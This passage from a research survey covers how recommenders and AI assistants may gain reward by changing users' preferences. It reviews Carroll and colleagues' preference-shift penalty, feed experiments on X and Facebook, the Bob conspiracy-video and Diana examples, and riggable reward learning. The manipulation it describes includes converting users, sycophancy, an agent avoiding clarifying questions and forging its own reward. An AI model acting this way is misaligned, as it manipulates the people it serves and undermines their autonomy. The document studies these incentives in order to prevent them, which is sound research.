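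The simulation also assumes that articles from the other side make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research by Bail and colleagues, but Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Levy in which users who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues propose that a company predict how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it, and penalise changes it has no reason to trust. They represent both a user's preferences and an item as lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's engagement value to that user. The method has five steps.

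1. The company collects records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. It trains a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from her history, and tests the estimates by how well they predict her next choice.
2. It simulates the new recommender. The network supplies a user's likely preferences, the recommender shows her a list, she picks an item, and her choice becomes part of the history for the next round.
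3. It repeats the simulation with a recommender that shows random items. The resulting "natural preference shifts" stand for how she would have developed without the system.
4. It values every item she chose under the new recommender three times: by the preferences she has at that moment, by those she started with, and by those she would have had with random items.
5. It trains the recommender to maximise a weighted sum of the three values. Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight.

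Suppose that one video has values of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.2 on these three measures, and another has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A recommender that maximises engagement chooses the first video. The penalised recommender adds the three values, which gives 0.4 for the first video and 1.5 for the second, so it chooses the second. The user would also have enjoyed that video if the system had not influenced her.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more consistently, which makes them more profitable. The table gives total engagement value over ten steps for recommenders trained directly on these users.

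| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement by changing its users' tastes. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement from 7.5 to 5.3, a drop of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, though few companies would consider it so.

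A real company could not observe its users' preferences and would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders on the network's simulated users, the penalised system still did far better on the true sum of the three values (15.5, compared with 3.4 without the penalty). The network's estimates also ranked the penalised system higher, but they put the unpenalised system's sum at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on them would therefore have identified the worse system but greatly underestimated the problem.

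The choice of baseline causes another problem. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. They use random items instead, which at least prevents the recommender from steering the user. But someone who discovers chess through a good recommendation might never have found it in a random feed, so the method penalises that change too. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem for systems that judge recommendations by a stored model of the user's tastes. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system with an outdated model will keep political articles from her.

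Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. Their results are therefore evidence about the penalty and about what can happen, but not about how often manipulation happens.

### Reasons to doubt that deployed systems do this

Real people are harder to change than simulated ones. A video that makes someone slightly more predictable next month may add very little to a platform's reward, and that small gain is hard to detect in noisy training data. Whether the video gets clicks today is a much larger and clearer signal.

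Extreme content may earn those clicks immediately. Stray and colleagues cite studies finding that sensational, moralising, toxic and hostile posts receive more engagement. A recommender trained only on immediate clicks would favour such posts even if they never changed anyone. If they do make people more extreme, as partisan television may have done before recommenders existed, that is a harm, but the system was rewarded for appealing to tastes people already had.

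Later clicks can also increase without any change in preferences. Someone who has always liked woodworking may discover a channel about it and watch fifty of its videos. A long-horizon recommender would be rewarded for showing her the first video, and she would probably be glad to have seen it.

However, some companies use methods that can take later engagement into account. Carroll and colleagues mention work led by YouTube and Meta on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to build such systems into its platform. Russell's second claim could be true of these systems, but testing it requires evidence from real users.

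Audits of what platforms recommend have not settled whether recommender systems change users' preferences. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study of YouTube that found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. It also describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's analysis of 800 political channels, which found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over radical content. Such audits record what the system shows, but users' preferences may stay the same whatever they see.

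### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can measure changes in users. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users by replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues summarise the effects on political attitudes, including polarisation, as null.

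Switching an algorithm off may reveal little if it has already had its effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested both directions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, assigning the feeds at random. Before the experiment, 1,206 of these users had been on the chronological feed. Among them, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed:

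- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- Their overall index of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

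Switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's partisanship or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm made users more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who later turn it off still see posts from the accounts they already follow. The researchers caution that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

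This is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions and habits, but it doesn't show that X's system gained from the change. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the system was at least partly showing people what was already popular. Gauthier and colleagues also say that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, which may be unrelated to clicks. Russell's account suggests that users would become more extreme, but polarisation did not rise.

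Researchers have changed how people feel about the opposing party by reordering their social media feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, then moved these posts up or down the feed. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of them became about two points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about two points warmer.

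Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes last, and whether they reduce engagement on the platforms. Their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election. Each person received either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, while others challenged political stereotypes or added news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades.

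The researchers found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

The effects on engagement are more relevant to Russell's claim. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's algorithm had already been keeping people on the site for as long as possible, no outside reranking could have increased their use. An algorithm that missed this gain seems unlikely to have learned the subtler method of changing its users, though X may be maximising something other than time spent on a desktop.

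Evidence that YouTube's recommendations strongly affect polarisation is also lacking. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues group the study with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which rankings changed as participants responded to them. A ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement produced a more polarised audience and more consumption of ideologically extreme content than a neutral ranking did. Critics of engagement-based ranking fear this feedback loop, but it can arise without changing anyone's tastes if each person finds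 more of what they already liked.

### What would show that a system profits from changing tastes

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A system that would show the same extreme video in both worlds is exploiting existing tastes, but one that shows it only where the video changes users' preferences has learned to exploit that change.

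To test whether a recommender tampers with its users' preferences, a platform could train one version to maximize engagement over several months and another to maximize only immediate engagement, then assign users to them at random. This would approximate a comparison with a recommender trained on people whose preferences never respond to what they see, which nobody can build. From time to time, the platform would show both groups the same randomly selected posts, so that differences in their clicks would reflect their tastes rather than their feeds. The results would suggest tampering if the long-horizon recommender got fewer clicks early on, its users' responses to the shared posts then shifted, and that shift accounted for its later gains. The check on tastes is essential because a recommender may also get fewer clicks early on while it learns what a new user likes or introduces her to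 something she will enjoy.

None of the field experiments described here made this comparison. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm, while Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues replaced part of a platform's ranking with their own. These experiments can show that a feed changes people, but not whether the platform's training rewarded it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues came closest, by training recommenders on the same simulated readers with and without the method that revealed the incentive. Researchers would need control over how a platform trains its recommender to repeat this with real readers, and a browser extension can't provide that control.

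## Bob and the conspiracy videos: which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even a platform that could measure exactly how its recommender changes each user would have to decide whether to serve the preferences she had before the change or those she has afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies this decision with a formal model in which the machine can change what a person wants, a possibility that assistance games normally rule out. The paper compares eight ways of counting changing preferences and concludes that each either rewards influence people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

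Its opening example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

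### A model in which the system can change the reward

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which replaces the single reward function with one for each "cognitive state" θ the person could be in.

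1. The world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ.
2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world moves to a new state and the person to a new θ, with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a.
4. Every reward function in the family gives the step a score, so the same step can be good by the person's old preferences and bad by her new ones.

In the assistance game, θ stood for fixed preferences, but here it changes and covers anything in the person that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that moment. Current methods cannot cleanly separate a preference from a false belief or a craving. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count a change of belief as a change of reward, but they accept that their model often will. The model therefore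 treats savers who have acquired a taste for risk the same way as savers who wrongly think a fund cannot lose money.

A policy is optimal with respect to preferences θ if no other policy earns more reward when θ's reward function scores every step. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, and the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which reward functions should count.

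Carroll and colleagues argue that engineers can't avoid this decision by treating the person's state of mind as another fact about the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it. They say this either leaves open which preferences should count or implicitly favours whatever the person prefers at each moment.

The paper measures influence against the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences her. This definition includes side effects. An objective that rewarded a system for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people, even though it didn't reward the change itself.

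### When converting Bob pays

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. His two possible selves score the system's actions like this:

| | Showing the videos | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
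| His preferences as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a second example, about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. The original Bob never wants to see the videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even if he recovered. No policy is optimal for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

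Suppose the system is rewarded at each step according to the preferences Bob has at that step. The first video earns −100 points because Bob still has his original preferences when he watches it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, converting him and keeping him converted earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon (steps) | Converting Bob | Doing nothing | Converting Bob, by his original preferences |
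|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 | −500 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

With a horizon of two steps, a system that converts Bob recovers its initial loss but still gets less total reward than if it had left him alone. With a horizon of three or more steps, every optimal policy converts him.

Defenders of this objective can say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted, and that if he isn't, the original Bob should have scored his conversion far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two selves would keep giving more extreme scores without end. Adding the scores makes sense only if 100 points mean the same to both selves, and nobody knows how to check that.

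In one of the paper's examples, a person in her original state scores the system's inaction at 5 and its influence on her at 0. In her influenced state, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over ten steps it totals 50, whereas influencing her nine times and stopping at the last step totals 185. A system that maximizes the total score will therefore influence her against the preference of both selves, because her influenced self scores both options higher.

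### Eight objectives

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at the time is only one of eight objectives. The table lists them all and shows how each would affect Bob.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Reason for choosing it | What it does to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | She is the one living through it | Converts him if the horizon is at least three steps | Rewards moving people into states of mind that give higher scores |
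| Final reward | The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts him, even with a horizon of one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | New preferences cannot raise the score | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Lock-in, and sometimes influence away from the initial preferences |
| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had at that step under inaction | People can develop, but without the system steering them | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim for anything better than her natural development, and can still reward influence |
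| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with every policy that influences her ruled out | Removes influence completely | Leaves him alone | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | The system cannot gain from a future it ignores | Leaves the original Bob alone, but keeps showing videos to a conspiracy theorist | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
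| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct, such as those of a better-informed self | Some preferences deserve more authority | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone must make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | No possible self should lose by the system's existence | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if its total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because each video lowers the total under his original preferences by 110 points compared with inaction.

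Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over many steps, since each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. They list RLHF for language models under both final reward and myopic reward. It resembles final reward because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have changed their minds. It also resembles myopic reward because training usually scores one answer at a time.

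For Bob, these two readings of RLHF give opposite results. With a horizon of one step, a video is worth −100 by the preferences he has beforehand and +100 by those he has afterwards, while inaction is worth +10 by either measure. Myopic reward therefore leaves him alone, and final reward converts him. (One table in the paper lists Bob's conversion as optimal at every horizon, which is true of final reward but not of real-time reward.)

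The final-reward reading fits sycophancy well, but the model assumes that the person being influenced also gives the scores. In training like InstructGPT's, a fixed reward model gives the scores, so a chatbot would get no extra reward for changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues claim only that current methods are similar to their objectives under simplifying assumptions. The match is closest for the recommenders, where the clicks come from the same user whose preferences change.

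### Lock-in, and Derek the poet

Initial reward has the advantage that persuasion cannot change the preferences used for scoring, but it works badly when those preferences were bad to begin with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he recovered his old outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Keeping a person at the preferences he held when the reward was learned is called lock-in. Relearning the reward every few months may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has kept in place will express the same ones again.

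Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from its client and then trains on long simulated conversations to score well by that model. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the adapted example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will talk him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even though each further step is worth −10 by his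 new preferences. Different numbers could make his misery arbitrarily large.

Natural-shift reward, the objective closest to the 2022 penalty on preference shifts, fails in the same way for Derek. If the assistant had left him alone, he would still want to be a poet, so this objective also scores every step by the preferences he would have had then.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step on, so a developer might try to prevent it by shortening the horizon. Earlier researchers disagreed about this approach. Some recommended short horizons, while others found influence that increases reward within a single step, or that a longer horizon removes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

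- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that trains on three-step interactions cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten.
- It gives the system time to recover what the influence cost, as with Bob.
- It exposes costs that arrive late.

The clickbait example shows the last effect. A sensational headline brings the recommender more reward than a news article at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and she values later recommendations less. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows her clickbait whenever she is willing to click on it, while one that plans further ahead shows her news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough to reward the recommender for getting users addicted.

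As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each later step. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse choice for all others. A developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to discourage influence would instead make it the better choice.

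The paper's main theorem concerns real-time reward over long horizons. It covers a setting with no randomness, in which a person has two cognitive states and a shift from one to the other cannot be undone. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the shift than it ever could without it, then for some sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy causes the shift. This is because the reward lost in making the shift is lost only once, while the gain continues. For example, if the shift loses 1,000 points and then adds 1 point per step, the system breaks even after 1,000 steps and is ahead from then on.

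The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the videos stop, but the arithmetic in his case leads to the same result. The theorem shows only that there is an incentive to influence preferences, and a real system might never discover that influence during training.

Developers may also misjudge how far into the future their systems optimize. In 2016 YouTube trained its recommender to predict how long a session would last after each recommendation, and the system picked the video with the longest predicted session. Although the system seems myopic because it considered only one recommendation at a time, the length of a session depends on everything the user and the system do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system leads to the policy that long-horizon training would have found.

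### What it means to do nothing

Three of the eight objectives and the definition of influence depend on the inaction policy. In Bob's case, inaction is harmless by design, because he returns to his original outlook whenever the system stops. Real systems rarely have such an option. A recommender, for example, has to show something, even if it is only a list sorted by date.

In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The user prefers clickbait in her normal state and news once she is disillusioned, so switching from either option to the other would leave one of these selves worse off. ParetoUD rejects any such switch, and therefore recommends whichever of the two the designer has defined as inaction.

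Leaving people as they are can also be the wrong aim. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short AI-generated dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If a believer would keep his belief when left alone, and currently prefers not to hear the arguments against it, ParetoUD would forbid such a conversation, however good the arguments were.

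ParetoUD also gives a veto to every version of a person that some policy could produce, including versions that only severe manipulation would produce. The conspiracy theorist Bob might become can therefore block an improvement that the actual Bob wants, even if nobody ever shows Bob a conspiracy video.

A designer could avoid vetoes by weighting Bob's selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and future selves value. If Bob's two selves have equal weight, conversion scores 0 points per step and inaction scores −45, so the system converts him. It would leave him alone only if the conspiracy theorist's weight were below about 35%. The designer can't determine the right weight from facts about Bob.

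### Influence that all the selves approve

ParetoUD permits influence when all the reachable reward functions favour it, but one of the paper's less plausible examples shows why this is not always reassuring. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but it is −5 by his new preferences, because he is worried and still falls short of his target.

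ParetoUD recommends making Charlie anxious. Each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one, so each approves of the policy when judging both outcomes by its own fixed preferences. But no reward function in the model scores the move from calm to anxiety. His score under the preferences he has at the time falls from −1 to −5, even though Carroll and colleagues describe their test as guaranteeing that no self is harmed. They mark this result as hard to assess and acknowledge that their model cannot directly express meta-preferences. Adding these would let Charlie object to being frightened, even in pursuit of a goal he shares.

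Constrained real-time reward avoids this problem. In the paper's tentative assessment, it behaves acceptably, or nearly so, in all five worked examples, because it chooses inaction every time. That may be fine for a video feed, but a language tutor or a therapist who never changed anyone's state of mind would be useless.

### Bob and Diana

The paper's most general argument concerns an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. The trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge has energised her, she values further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These values and the transitions between states are the same as in Bob's case.

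Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No objective based only on the mathematical structure of the two cases can produce both results. Under real-time reward, the trainer nudges Diana, but the recommender also converts Bob. Under ParetoUD, Bob keeps his old opinions, but Diana stays inactive. Carroll and colleagues' argument depends only on the claim that the two cases call for different treatment. They accept that nudging Diana may be wrong, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

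The obvious reply is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Bob comes to believe falsehoods, whereas Diana is only less tired and may have hired the trainer for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers could in principle add such facts to the model, but doubt that they could collect all the relevant ones for a system that operates everywhere. Given this reply, the argument shows only that a list of scores is not enough to identify good influence, not that no objective could identify it.

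The survey of eight objectives is similarly limited. Each objective fails in at least one invented example, which shows that none is safe everywhere. A developer who knows her setting well can still pick one that suits it, and the authors say this is easy in simple cases. They also remain cautiously optimistic about the general problem, because people often manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

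### Extensions since 2024

*Constructive Alignment* builds on the dynamic-reward model and objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. It overstates the problem by claiming that inaction always satisfies the criterion. Inaction always meets the requirement to be no worse than inaction, but ParetoUD still rejects it whenever another policy is better according to at least one reward function and worse according to none.

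The framework also tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, so it can distinguish Bob from Diana. One constraint forbids a system from increasing, on average, the factual errors on which a person's preferences rest. If the conspiracy videos are false, this rules out converting Bob but still permits nudging Diana. Another constraint requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, does not reject what happened. This would protect Derek, who regrets becoming a poet, but not Bob, who is delighted to have become a conspiracy theorist. Bob's protection therefore depends on someone being able to establish which videos are false. The framework is a theoretical sketch and does not specify how to measure such errors or how much regret to tolerate.

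Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study lock-in across a whole population. In their model, each user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of her values. Several forces act on her values at every step, including the people around her, her own experience and the assistant. Experience pulls her towards whatever values work best in current conditions, and the assistant pulls her towards its estimate, which is based on her past. The assistant then updates its estimate:

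new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × her current values

Here λ is the speed at which the assistant learns. Suppose that conditions change steadily by v per step, that experience pulls with strength w and the assistant with strength α, and that the other forces cancel out. The model's equations then imply that she settles at a constant distance behind current conditions:

distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

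With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, she lags by 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant of strength 0.2 that learns slowly (λ = 0.05) increases the lag to 0.5. If it learns ten times faster, the lag falls to 0.14. The assistant gains nothing by holding her back. It does so only because it is still acting on her old preferences.

In this model, people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, whether or not those values suit the world around them. A user's values and her assistant's estimate of them can therefore both stop suiting the world while she continues to trust the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and conclude that alignment should adapt over time. Their equations assume that an assistant pulls people towards their past values, so the results show what would happen if assistants did this but are not evidence that they do.

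An assistant that adapts quickly also comes closer to serving whatever its user wants at the moment. If its developer trained it to satisfy those momentary preferences as much as possible over a long horizon, it would have the same incentive as the system that converts Bob. The population model omits this danger because its assistants follow a fixed rule and do not plan.

To use any of these objectives, a developer would have to know which states of mind a person could reach and what would lead her there. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning reward functions from many people in different states and combining them with records of how people move between those states. This works only if people in the same state have the same reward function and the developer can tell which state each person is in. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends following the same people over time, because a single round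 of comparisons cannot show whether or how their preferences change.

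## Designs that remove the incentive to influence preferences

The eight objectives for Bob differ in whose preferences they count. A designer can also leave that question open and try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing his preferences. Researchers have tried this in three ways: preventing an agent from steering what it learns about its reward, leaving out any reward that reaches it through a person's preferences, and training it to ignore all later rewards. Even without an incentive to change someone's preferences, a system may still change them as a side effect.

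### Learning that an agent cannot steer

Some agents learn their reward function while acting on it, so an early action can affect what they learn later. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it scores 10, while one who adopts medicine scores 1. The child represents the agent, and the parents represent the people who give it feedback.

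A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. It is *unriggable* if the agent's actions do not change, on average, the reward function it ends up with, and *riggable* otherwise. The child's rule can fall into any of these classes, depending on how the parents would answer.

| What the child knows about the parents | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
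|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with either answer equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, they may disagree, and the child's goal then depends on whom it asks. The child cannot exploit this, because it doesn't know which parent would say banker. But an agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent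 wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

With a riggable process, an agent may choose an action that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose that the child's mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever goal is right. Asking the mother then yields 9 by the banker's reward function and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father yields 10 and 1, so asking the father is better by both. But the child compares the 9 it would score as a banker after asking the mother with the 1 it would score as a doctor after asking the father, so it asks the mother.

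Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept a guaranteed loss according to all of them. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, and subtracting the mother's fee from both is one example. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process gives the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one, provided the model includes enough possible worlds.

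The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided them. Until it had an answer, it gave the two reward functions equal weight. This made the money worth 5 to it, so it took the money. It earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, when it could have earned 0.9. An AI assistant that learned this way might avoid asking its user a question when the likely answer would make its job harder.

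One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent would have learned had it followed some fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. It can write a reward function itself and put it in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the contents.

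The drawback is that designers must decide a great deal in advance, including the default policy and what counts as "asking" or as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If designers can correct the rule later, the agent may benefit from getting them to correct it in its favour. The assistance game avoids this by fixing the person's preferences before the game begins.

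Armstrong's blog post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers a test for detecting steering from the outside. Suppose an AI scores 10 for turning someone into a fanatical banker and 1 for turning her into a fanatical doctor. If a researcher multiplies the doctor's score by 20, the AI will switch to producing doctors. An AI that could not affect her values would leave them the same under either scoring, so a large change in her values is a sign of manipulation. However, the AI could instead turn her into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. It would do this under almost any scoring, so her values would not change with the scoring and the AI would pass the test. The definition of riggability covers this case, since what the AI learns from a yes-man depends on what it suggests to her.

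### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows show what affects what. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest are other facts about the world. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that maximises clicks. For a news site, the arrows would be:

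- reader's original opinions → system's model of her opinions → article shown
- reader's original opinions → her later opinions
- article shown → her later opinions
- article shown → clicks
- her later opinions → clicks

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its action's effect on that variable alone would change its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. The recommender can therefore have an incentive to control the reader's later opinions, because a path leads from the article through those opinions to clicks. It cannot have one to control her original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the article. A designer can rule out the incentive from the graph alone if there is no such path. Otherwise, the designer also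 needs the probabilities and utilities to tell whether the incentive is present and how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues would remove the incentive by changing the recommender's utility. The recommender would maximise the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions, rather than her actual clicks. The article it shows would still affect her later opinions, but those opinions would no longer affect the utility.

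This works only if the predictor's estimates leave out clicks gained by changing readers' preferences. Suppose it learned from how much people clicked in the week after reading each article. If an angry column turned many past readers into partisans who clicked more, the predictor would give that column a high score, and the recommender would show it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that such a system would still adapt to how people respond to influence, even though the graph shows no incentive to influence them. Because the same graph describes both safe and unsafe predictors, it may not be enough to identify incentives from such graphs alone. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not include these effects, and suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if shown by itself.

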